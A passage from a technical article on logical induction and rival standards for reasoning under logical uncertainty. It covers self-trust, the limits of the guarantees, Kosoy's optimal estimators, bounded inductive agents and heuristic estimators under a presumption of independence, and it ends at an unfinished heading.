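The exception near the endpoints allows a logical inductor to handle paradoxical sentences. Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.80", a version of the sentence that made continuous orders necessary. If its price were well away from 0.80 infinitely often, a trader could exploit the inductor, so P_n(χ_n) tends to 0.80. The same holds for any rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

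The price ends up so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on. A share that costs about 0.80 is a fair bet if χ_n is true about 80% of the time. By the theorem on bias, the fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, though it need not converge. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can check what the price was on that day, and the price of χ_n then moves to 0 or 1.

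From some n on, e_n is such a sentence for W, because it is true exactly when W gives it a probability below 0.80. But W's probabilities for e_n keep jumping between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so inductive coherence doesn't ensure that they settle near 0.80.

### Trusting later beliefs

A reasoner that is sure it will assign a claim a higher probability tomorrow should raise the probability today. To state this for a logical inductor, we need its expected value for an uncertain quantity X between 0 and 1, such as one of its own future prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n as the average of the inductor's prices that day for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If those prices on day 4 are 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected value of X is 2.3/4, or 0.575.

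The difference between a logical inductor's price today, P_n(φ_n), and its expected value today for the price of φ_n on a later day f(n) tends to 0 as n grows. This holds if the sequence (φ_n) is efficiently computable and a machine can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). For instance, if a logical inductor gives a 25% chance that the later price will be 0.90 and a 75% chance that it will be 0.10, today's price should be close to 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30.

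Roughly, the self-trust theorem guarantees that if a logical inductor conditions on its later probability for φ_n being above 0.95, it assigns φ_n a probability of at least about 0.95. This holds even if its current unconditional probability for φ_n is low.

The exact theorem needs a soft threshold, because a sharp one would make it false. Suppose φ_n is the sentence "The price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50%". Conditional on the later price being 50% or more, φ_n is certainly false, so a good reasoner should give it a probability near 0, not 50%. The theorem therefore gives each possible later price a weight, which rises gradually from 0 at the threshold p to 1 slightly above it. Today's expected value of this weight, counted only where φ_n is true, must be at least p times its expected value overall, up to an error that tends to 0. If the logical inductor is nearly sure that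 the later price won't pass the threshold, both sides are close to 0 and the theorem is a very weak constraint.

W violates this as well. Suppose that at step n, W can't predict the digit that e_{2n} concerns, so it gives e_{2n} a probability of about 1/2. But T proves that W will be almost certain of e_{2n} at step 2n only if e_{2n} is false. W therefore gives e_{2n} a probability near 0 conditional on that later confidence.

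### The three standards compared

Every inductively coherent scheme is also coherent in the limit, so an inductively coherent scheme that lacks a property shows that neither standard guarantees it. In the table, "no" means a scheme can meet the standard without having the property. The entries that rely on W assume that the digits of π are unpredictable in the way described above.

| Property | Coherence in the limit | Inductive coherence | Logical induction |
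|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities converge to coherent limits | yes | yes | yes |
| Diagonal probabilities of easily generated theorems tend to 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Diagonal probabilities of a partition of fixed size add up to 1 in the limit | no | yes | yes |
| Learns which easily listed programs halt | no | yes | yes, from some unknown day on |
| Limits for independent sentences stay strictly between 0 and 1 | no | no | yes |
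| Gives pseudorandom sentences their frequency | no | no | yes, if they are pseudorandom relative to its own prices |
| Calibrated and unbiased | no | no | yes where the averages converge; otherwise only infinitely often |
| Keeps patterns it has learned | no | no | yes, if the limits follow an efficiently computable pattern |
| Adopts its later probabilities early | no | no | yes, for bounds that the later prices always reach |
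| Knows its own current probabilities | no | no | yes, except very near the ends of an interval |
| Settles near p on "my price is below p" | no | no | yes, for rational p strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Trusts its later beliefs | no | no | yes, with a soft threshold |

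## What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees for logical inductors in that table describe what happens eventually, but none gives a time by which it will happen. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this and several other gaps. They list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner about logical facts and show that logical inductors have 12. Logical inductors lack three others, because they don't run fast, don't become certain of every general claim whose instances all check out, and can't direct their computation at a chosen question. It is unclear whether they have the remaining two, which concern reasoning from false assumptions and using old evidence.

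In 2016, before logical induction was published, Open Philanthropy's reviewers raised some of the same problems when reading the papers on inductive coherence and EvOp.

### Any finite number of days can go wrong

Setting every price to 0 on day 23 doesn't stop a logical inductor from being one, and neither does ruining its first trillion days. Suppose P is a logical inductor, and P′ has arbitrary prices up to day N and the same prices as P after that. If an efficient trader exploited P′, we could turn it into a trader that exploits P:

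1. Write the prices of P′ for the first N days into the trader's program. They fit in a finite list.
2. Place no orders until day N + 1.
3. From then on, place the old trader's orders, using the stored prices wherever its formulas refer to the first N days.

The new trader skips only the trades that the old one made by day N. Those trades involve finitely many shares, so the two traders' net worths differ by a bounded amount in every plausible world. The new trader would therefore exploit P, which is impossible because P is a logical inductor. So P′ is a logical inductor too.

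Inductive coherence has the same weakness, because all three of its conditions are about limits.

One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers doubted that we can learn anything from such a standard about a system that thinks for a finite time and then acts. The reviewer also argued that recognising patterns makes a system more powerful but not necessarily safer. A system that misses a pattern may do no harm if it stays suitably uncertain, whereas an inductively coherent system can be wrongly certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time.

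The reviewer thought that studying working systems would teach us more, and gave AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an example. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position. If it can force a win from one position, it can also force a win from any position that lets it move to that one, and its estimates should reflect this. The reviewer expected it would be easy to prove that they do in the long run, but cared more about finding faults in a fixed system. For example, Q-learning, a method for learning how much reward to expect from actions, systematically overestimates the reward. Researchers identified this fault and developed a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects it.

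An external reviewer compared inductive coherence to E. M. Gold's 1960s work on language learning. Gold asked whether a learner would eventually settle on the right language. Computer scientists have largely replaced that question with Leslie Valiant's question of whether a learner will probably be approximately correct after a stated amount of data.

Soares gave the most direct reply when answering criticism of another MIRI paper. He agreed that real systems will rely on heuristics, but argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. This is a good reason to want a theory of ideal reasoning, but the theorem on finite changes makes his argument harder to apply here. Whatever prices a system gives over a finite period, some logical inductor gives the same ones, so aiming to approximate a logical inductor doesn't constrain those prices. A designer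 would have to choose a particular logical inductor to approximate, and the criterion doesn't help with that choice.

### How long learning takes

Ideally, we could take any theorem and any tolerance and calculate a day after which the theorem's price stays within that tolerance of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can do this for even one logical inductor.

Suppose a program f could take any sentence φ and any ε > 0 and compute a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem of T. We could then test whether T proves φ by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a positive whole number b and a day after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ isn't a theorem, only the second succeeds, because non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below 1. The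 searches would therefore decide which sentences T proves. No program can do that, so f can't exist.

This proof doesn't cover inductively coherent schemes, because they may lack non-dogmatism. But the argument about the program d in the first section shows that, for these schemes too, no program can compute, for every sentence, a step after which the sentence's probability stays within 1/4 of its limit.

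Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices take to converge, but they leave its size as an open question.

The market-based algorithm limits how often it can undervalue a proved theorem. Suppose the twentieth trader on the firm's list finds a proof of a theorem φ and then buys one share of φ on each day when the price is below 0.90. To keep its orders continuous, it buys gradually less between 0.90 and 0.91. It takes no risk, and it gains at least 0.10 on each share bought below 0.90. With a budget of 1, its winnings must stay below 3 × 2²¹, or about 6.3 million, so the price can be below 0.90 on at most about 63 million days after the trader finds the proof.

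But nothing limits how far apart those days are, so the last of them may come arbitrarily late. The program is also likely to come much later in the list than twentieth. If the firm lists programs in order of length, a 30-bit program may be about the billionth, and the limit on the number of bad days then has some 300 million digits.

A reviewer of the EvOp paper for Open Philanthropy found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power in answering a question about limited computing power. The objection applies to logical induction as well. (The same reviewer found gaps in EvOp's convergence proof, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. The theorems about logical inductors have separate proofs.)

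One response is to protect against fewer traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their construction would still work if restricted to linear-time traders, whose running time grows in proportion to n, though it would lose some of its guarantees.

"Logical Induction" also suggests a practical experiment in which one could choose a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then replace the brute-force search for prices with gradient descent, which improves an approximate answer in small steps. Future experiments would have to show whether such a program learns logical patterns well.

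### One sentence in two sequences

The theorems about frequencies and calibration concern infinite sequences, so they cover a single sentence only as a member of some sequence. A sentence can belong to sequences with different frequencies. Let S be "the a(101)th digit of π is a 7", where a is the Ackermann function, and assume as before that nobody can efficiently predict such digits. Consider two lists:

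- List A has "the a(n)th digit of π is a 7" at every position n, so S is at position 101. Its frequency is 10%.
- List B has "the a(n)th digit of π is even" at every position n except 101, where it has S. Its frequency is 50%.

Both lists are quick to write, and one unusual member doesn't affect a long-run frequency. By the frequency theorem, the diagonal prices tend to 0.10 for list A and 0.50 for list B. S is on both diagonals on day 101.

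| Price of S on day 101 | Distance from A's frequency | Distance from B's frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

All three prices are compatible with both limits. Most people would choose 0.10, because S is on list B only by a special exception, but the criterion doesn't favour the more natural list.

The conflict disappears if the lists share infinitely many sentences. Let list C have "the a(n)th digit of π is a 7" at odd positions and "the a(n)th digit of π is not a 7" at even ones. In the long run, half of its sentences are true. But a fast machine can pick out the odd positions, where only 10% are true, so list C isn't pseudorandom and the theorem doesn't assign it a price of 0.50. The sentences at odd positions are the same as list A's, so their prices tend to 0.10. In general, if two pseudorandom lists have the same sentence at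 infinitely many positions, and a fast machine can pick out those positions, the lists must have the same frequency.

The conflict can therefore affect only finitely many sentences for any two such lists. That doesn't much help someone with a single question to answer. The market-based algorithm helps somewhat because it gives more weight to traders that come earlier in its ordering. If shorter programs come first, a trader that bets on list A has an advantage over one whose program must also include an exception for position 101. But this advantage depends on the order of the traders, which the criterion doesn't restrict.

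In a 2014 paper, Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, which seems to support the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much support it provides. Their theorems guarantee that a logical inductor's price for the conjecture converges, and that it tends to 1 if T proves the conjecture. They don't determine the price on the day of Zhang's proof or how far the proof should move it.

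An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy asked the more basic question of why a decision maker should care about a list in which each sentence implies the next. One answer is that the convergence condition has useful consequences, such as the theorem about endless lists of rivals. Logical induction provides a better answer, because the condition follows from its requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

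### Certainty after checking every instance

Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner's probability for a general claim should approach 1 as it checks more and more instances and finds them all true. This requirement seems reasonable, but it conflicts with other reasonable requirements. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the central result at a workshop in July 2013.

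Sawin and Demski's result concerns two kinds of logical statement. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number x has property F", where a program can check F for any given x. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y are related by G", where a program can check G for any given pair. Π₂ statements are harder to test, because a search that hasn't found a suitable y may just need more time. They proved that if a computable method converges to certainty about all true Π₁ statements and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ statements.

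A self-referential sentence shows how the conflict arises. (This is one way to derive it, not necessarily Sawin and Demski's.) Assume that T proves only true statements about arithmetic. Suppose an approximation scheme has coherent limits, and every true Π₁ statement has a limiting probability of 1. Let σ be the sentence

"There are whole numbers N and k such that P_n(σ) is at most 1 − 1/k for every n ≥ N."

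Suppose σ is true, and take numbers N and k that make it true. Then the statement "P_n(σ) is at most 1 − 1/k for every n ≥ N" is true, and it is Π₁ because we can check each instance by running the scheme. Its limiting probability is therefore 1. The statement implies σ, so the limit for σ is 1 as well. But then P_n(σ) must eventually rise above 1 − 1/k, which contradicts the choice of N and k.

So σ is false. P_n(σ) therefore never stays below any fixed number less than 1, and since it converges, its limit must be 1. Then the limit for "not σ" is 0. But "not σ" is true, so T can't refute it, and non-dogmatism requires its limit to be above 0. "Not σ" is also a Π₂ statement, because it means that for every N and k there is some n ≥ N with P_n(σ) above 1 − 1/k.

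As Garrabrant and colleagues describe it, Sawin and Demski's result is that no computable method can approach beliefs that are non-dogmatic, weakly coherent and certain of every general claim whose instances are all true. They add that if the beliefs must be fully coherent in the limit, this is impossible even when they are allowed to be dogmatic.

Hutter and colleagues keep the requirement on general claims and weaken non-dogmatism, but their probabilities can't be computably approximated. They can't keep full non-dogmatism because it conflicts with the requirement on general claims when applied to the claim that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it can't refute this claim, so full non-dogmatism would give the claim a positive probability. But every instance of Peano Arithmetic's consistency is a theorem, so the requirement on general claims gives inconsistency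 probability 0.

Logical inductors are non-dogmatic and computable, so they never become certain of a generalisation that T doesn't prove. Its limiting price stays below 1 even if every instance is true. This arguably matters little for decisions, since any particular decision depends on finitely many instances, and the diagonal prices of provable instances still tend to 1. It does matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the generalisation is true, because non-dogmatism keeps the limit above 0 without determining how close to 1 it should be.

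### What to think about next

Suppose a reasoner's probability for φ is 0.50, and it can pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true. Buying the ticket now would gain it nothing on average. It has an hour to think before deciding, and can spend the hour on either of two questions. Thinking about the first will leave its probability for φ at 0.50, so that hour is worth nothing. Thinking about the second will move the probability to 0.90 or 0.10, each with probability 1/2. At 0.90 the reasoner buys the ticket for an average gain of 0.40, and at 0.10 it declines, so that hour is worth 0.20 on average.

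Neither inductive coherence nor the logical induction criterion requires a reasoner to choose which questions to work on. The market-based algorithm can't make this choice, because it computes prices in the same order whatever decision someone faces. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. That person would want the algorithm to focus on sentences that might imply or refute the conjecture, but there is no obvious way to make it do so. In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes.

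"Logical Induction" offers the purely speculative idea that a separate program could allocate the computing time. This program might consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are likely to bear on Goldbach's conjecture, and sometimes decide that training the inductor further is the best use of that time.

### Impossible assumptions and old evidence

In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. For example, some elliptic curves, which are defined by cubic equations, would lack a property called modularity. Andrew Wiles completed a proof of the theorem in 1994, so assuming it is false now leads to a contradiction. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2, but the earlier answer about elliptic curves still seems better.

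Before a logical inductor sees a proof that an assumption is false, it may well have reasonable probabilities conditional on that assumption. Afterwards, its probability for the assumption tends to 0, and calculating a conditional probability means dividing by that number. Suppose it assigns probability 0.0001 to "Fermat's last theorem is false" and 0.00009 to that claim combined with some consequence. The conditional probability of the consequence is then 0.90. If the first probability were 0.0002, the conditional probability would be 0.45. Both 0.0001 and 0.0002 are very close to 0, as the theorems require, so the theorems give no reason to prefer either answer.

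Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor would answer sensibly when asked what would happen if a program gave an output that it will not give. They consider this gap important for decision making, because an agent comparing its options may have to ask that question about its own program.

Old evidence, such as Mercury's orbit for Einstein's theory of gravity, raises a different problem. Logical inductors can use it in a weak sense, since they keep finding new patterns in facts they have already seen. But Einstein also had to invent the theory, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors do this only by brute force, trying every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns. A trader in the market-based algorithm can use old facts to decide what to buy, but it gets no credit for explaining them because it starts to earn money only on the day it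 enters the market.

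## Other standards for limited reasoners and when to use them

SHA-256 is a standard procedure that scrambles its input into a string of 256 bits. Let *search* be a program that applies SHA-256 to every 256-bit string and outputs 1 if any result is all zeros, and 0 otherwise. There are about 10⁷⁷ such strings, so nobody will ever run *search* to the end. What probability should a reasoner give today to "*search* outputs 1"?

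Inductive coherence and the logical induction criterion both allow arbitrary values on any given day, so neither rules out any answer to a question like this one. Other researchers have proposed standards that deal more directly with such questions, but each lacks something that logical induction provides.

### Coherence over a short list of sentences

In 2004, Gaifman proposed applying the laws of probability only to a limited stock of sentences instead of the whole language. In a simple version, the stock contains k basic sentences and every sentence that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Each basic sentence is true or false, which gives 2ᵏ cases. The reasoner crosses out the cases that contradict what it has worked out so far. Its probabilities meet the standard if they are a weighted mixture of the remaining cases.

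For *search*, let the basic sentences be "*search* outputs 1", "*search* outputs 0" and Z, "SHA-256 turns some 256-bit string into all zeros". There are eight cases. Once the reasoner sees that *search* has exactly one output, four remain, and it may still give "*search* outputs 1" probability 0.60 and Z probability 0.20. Once it also sees that "*search* outputs 1" and Z are equivalent, only two cases remain, and it must give both sentences the same probability.

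We can check whether a reasoner meets this standard on a particular day, which is impossible for inductive coherence. With ten basic sentences, there are at most 1,024 cases to check. But the standard allows both 0.01 and 0.99 for *search*, and whether a reasoner meets it depends on which sentences are in the stock and how much the reasoner has noticed about them.

Any particular stopping point is also hard to justify. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* presents an argument that if a rational person must take every simple logical step, a perfectly rational person must be logically omniscient. The full record of a run of *search* is a long chain of such steps, so anyone still unsure of the output has missed some step that would be obvious on its own.

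### Accuracy and logical ignorance

Some philosophers defend the laws of probability by appealing to accuracy instead of bets. They argue that anyone who breaks these laws has less accurate opinions than someone who obeys them. One common measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the square of the gap between a probability and the truth value, 0 or 1. Suppose a reasoner gives "*search* outputs 1" probability 0.70 and "*search* outputs 0" probability 0.50. Lowering each by 0.10 reduces the total error whatever the output is:

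| Probabilities for outputs 1 and 0 | Error if the output is 1 | Error if the output is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |

No other pair of probabilities beats 0.60 and 0.40 in both columns. But only one column describes a logically possible case. If *search* outputs 1, the last column is impossible, and without it the best choice is 1 and 0. The accuracy argument therefore requires logical omniscience if only logically possible cases count, but not if cases the reasoner hasn't ruled out also count.

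Hacking made a similar change to the Dutch book argument in 1967. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) builds on Hacking's idea to develop a Bayesian theory that permits logical ignorance. The theory has rules for a reasoner's probabilities at one time and for revising them after learning a logical fact, and it also covers when logical ignorance is irrational. In the table, a proof that *search* outputs 1 would remove the last column and move the probabilities to 1 and 0.

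In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring object that some proposals of this kind replace omniscience with another idealisation, while others give up logical ability altogether. Of the theories covered earlier, the first complaint applies to Garber's, whose agents must have a perfect command of "and", "or" and "not". The second applies to Hacking's, whose agents can count as rational while knowing almost no logic.

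*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) instead represents one state of mind by several sets of probabilities, each tied to a different kind of choice. For example, a person may answer "391" at once when asked for 17 × 23, yet hesitate when asked whether 391 is prime. The theory requires only a local form of coherence, so it doesn't require the person to have already noticed that the first answer settles the second question.

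These theories concern what a reasoner may believe given the logic it has noticed. They don't identify a best estimate for a question that is too hard to answer.

### The lowest average error

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a bet about a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend claims that the number is composite and offers ten to one. By the prime number theorem, about 6.3% of numbers of this size are prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance that it is prime. It isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4, giving about 24% (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%). At ten to one, betting that the number is prime is worthwhile if the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%, so this was a good bet even though it loses, since the number turns out to be 271 × 28,099.

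To make sense of "good", Kosoy considers many questions of the same kind. For each size k, there is a probability distribution over questions x, and f(x) is 1 if the answer to x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P that runs in time polynomial in k is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/kᵈ for every d. Kosoy also allows other error terms, and estimators that use random bits or "advice", a short string chosen in advance for each k.

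Primality can't serve as a formal example of a hard question, because it can be tested in polynomial time. Kosoy instead uses one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose h is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Each question is whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, given h(x) and a random string y. Kosoy proves that the estimator that always answers 1/2 is optimal. Its average squared error is 0.25. If a rival had an error of 0.24, we could turn its estimates into guesses by answering yes with the estimated probability. These guesses would be wrong at most √0.24, or about 49%, of the time. A known theorem about one-way functions shows that no efficient program can sustain such an advantage.

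Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Their values for mutually exclusive events add up in a suitable sense, and they are calibrated under certain assumptions about advice. If an estimator gives a fraction α of the questions a value between a and b, the fraction of those questions whose answer is yes lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α). With ε = 0.0001, the margin √(ε/α) is 0.02 when α = 0.25 and 0.10 when α = 0.01.

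Optimal estimators also partly answer a question that logical induction leaves open, which is what would follow from a false assumption. Under certain conditions, two optimal estimators conditioned on the same assumption must nearly agree on average, even on questions where the assumption is false. One condition is that no fast program can easily identify those questions.

Proving that an estimator is optimal usually requires showing that no efficient program can do better, which is often very difficult. With enough advice and a weaker error term, an optimal estimator exists for every family of questions, but the advice may be impossible to compute. A more practical result covers families for which an efficient program can generate questions together with roughly unbiased estimates of the answers. For the one-way function, such a program picks x and y first and then computes h(x), so it can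 output the answer with the question, even though someone who sees only the question doesn't know the answer. The estimator tests every program up to a certain length on these examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. With a limit of 20 bits, Kosoy's method tests about two million programs on 20⁴, or 160,000, examples.

To see whether this gives a probability for *search*, we can replace it with a sequence of programs that search for longer and longer strings of zeros, with one question for each k. Without advice, an optimal estimator must be, in the limit, at least as accurate as a program that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. At each k, one of those two programs has no error, so the estimator's error must tend to 0. If no efficient program can find the answers, no optimal estimator exists. With advice, one does exist, but only because the advice can contain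 the answers.

The standard works much better if each question concerns a random target string instead of zeros. Suppose that SHA-256 and its longer versions reach about 63% of targets, and that no efficient program can tell which ones. Always answering 0.63 is then optimal up to rounding, with an average squared error of 0.233, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.50. (Someone who picks a string and scrambles it gets a target with a known answer, but the answer is always yes, so this isn't a suitable source of examples.)

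Kosoy also considers slow programs in general. In one family of questions, each question is whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input within 2ᵏ steps. Kosoy uses randomly drawn programs to construct a family that is as hard as any other of this type with efficiently generated inputs. Under some technical conditions, an optimal estimator for that family would yield an optimal estimator for each of the others.

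A logical inductor's guarantees apply to a sequence of questions, one per day, while those of Kosoy's estimators apply to an average over many possible questions of each size. Kosoy's estimators are also fast, but they don't cover all of logic. Kosoy doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on it.

### Choices instead of prices

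A reasoner often needs a decision more than a probability. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one decision after another. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

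1. *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
2. *Coverage.* If an efficient hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The total of rewards minus promises in these tests must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

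For example, suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure reward x_t or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which we assume it can't predict. One hypothesis always recommends x_t and promises exactly x_t. The reward always equals the promise, so the agent's estimate can be below x_t only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. After 100,000 tests, its rewards exceed its promises by about 1,000 in total, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same holds for any other promise below 1/2.

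The agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of x_t and 1/2 in the limit. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the sure reward when x_t is above 1/2, apart from a share of mistakes that shrinks to zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if a fast program can identify an option with a reward of at least L_t in each round t, then in the limit a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of L_t. A BRIA therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards look random to the agent.

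The criterion also handles decisions that depend on the agent's own program. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1/2, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice, and the other option would then always look better. A BRIA learns to choose A almost always and to expect a reward of about 1/2. It doesn't need to know what reward B would have given, because the theory never assigns a reward to an option that the agent didn't take.

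Using a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected reward fails because the agent has no reliable probability for what would happen if it took an option that it never takes. It could wrongly expect no reward from an option that always gives 0.90, and never find out. A BRIA can't make this mistake forever, because a hypothesis that recommends the option and predicts a reward of 0.90 is always correct. Occasional random choices would also solve the problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require them. They conjecture that logical inductors with such choices could be used to build BRIAs.

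Their construction holds an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance in each round, for example 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so none is shut out forever. But the total allowance paid in a round shrinks towards 0, which limits how much the agent overestimates its rewards. With the example allowance, it overestimates by at most about 0.012 per round on average over the first 1,000 rounds.

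Hypotheses late in the list may have to wait a very long time. With this rule, the hundredth would need about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds to save enough from its allowance to bid 0.50. Each round takes little computation, though. If the hypotheses run within a given time limit, a BRIA can run in that limit multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like, although it can't run within the limit itself except in trivial cases.

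For *search*, the agent would never receive its reward, so the theory doesn't apply directly. It would apply to a series of smaller searches, if someone completed each one after the agent chose. Suppose that in each round the agent can either bet on a small search, for a reward of 1 if it succeeds, or take a sure 0.60. If the results look random to the agent and 63% of the searches succeed, the agent will earn at least 0.63 per round on average in the limit. But its estimates need not form a coherent set of probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could ensure that they do.

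BRIAs can also play games against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time, but the criterion guarantees only that each player gets at least what it could secure by a fixed choice against the worst reply.

A recent framework, embedded universal predictive intelligence, takes a Bayesian approach to agents that predict each other. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict another if its initial beliefs give the truth positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. Reflective oracles, the imaginary devices mentioned earlier, are one way to meet this condition. The new framework uses a different construction. A researcher working on a related approach places it about halfway between logical induction and a version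 of Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles.

### Estimates that arguments can revise

A cryptographer wouldn't need a long series of bets to estimate the chance that *search* outputs 1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give the usual reasoning. If the output bits of SHA-256 are unbiased and independent, each string gives all zeros with probability 2^(−256). If the results for different strings are also independent, the probability that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ strings gives all zeros is

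1 − (1 − 2^(−256))^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

The estimate assumes these quantities are independent because no one knows of a connection between them. Nobody has proved that they are independent in the relevant sense, and a new argument could overturn the estimate. Christiano and colleagues call this assumption the presumption of independence, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in much the same form in 2012.

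It also gives an estimate for twin primes. Near 10,000, a number is prime with probability about 1/9.2. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives a probability of about 1/85 for both, so we should expect roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. This estimate ignores that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The range contains four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, which is more than expected but not astonishing.

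The same method can go badly wrong. It also predicts, with probability 1, that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. A further argument shows that this is false, because one of the two numbers is always even and 2 is the only even prime. The original probability accounted for randomness in where the primes fall, but not for the chance that such an argument would change the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess for X. They ask for six properties:

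- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- If someone supplies a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They know of no estimator with all six. One simple estimator that fails is the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, and the others are 0. But the midpoint is 1/2 for each, so the four estimates add up to 2 instead of 1.

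Assuming independence can give wrong estimates even for small logical circuits. Take three random input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and let w be 1 if exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1. Let A be "w and (z₁ or z₂)", let B be "w and (z₂ or z₃)", and let the output be 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1. If we treat every step as independent, A and B each have probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the output has probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 1/4, because A and B both depend on w and tend to be 1 together. (Christiano and colleagues have an example with the same numbers.) If we add an argument that A and B are both 1 on a quarter of all inputs, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is correct.

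Their best attempt at a general estimator for circuits accepts such advice about which connections to track, but it often gives probability estimates below 0 or above 1. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continues the work on circuits. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For instance, if it can predict that its estimates for a certain type of circuit are 0.10 too low on average, it should already have raised them.

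A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the new estimate is further off than the old one. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this. Christiano and colleagues therefore want an estimator that stays close to the right estimate once it has a good argument, even if someone adds misleading ones.

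A logical inductor would respond to the argument about twin primes or SHA-256 only after learning that similar arguments had led to good predictions elsewhere. A heuristic estimator should respond as soon as it receives the argument, but nobody has yet defined one that accepts good arguments without also accepting bad ones.

### Which standard to use

The right choice depends on what the reasoner needs the probability for:

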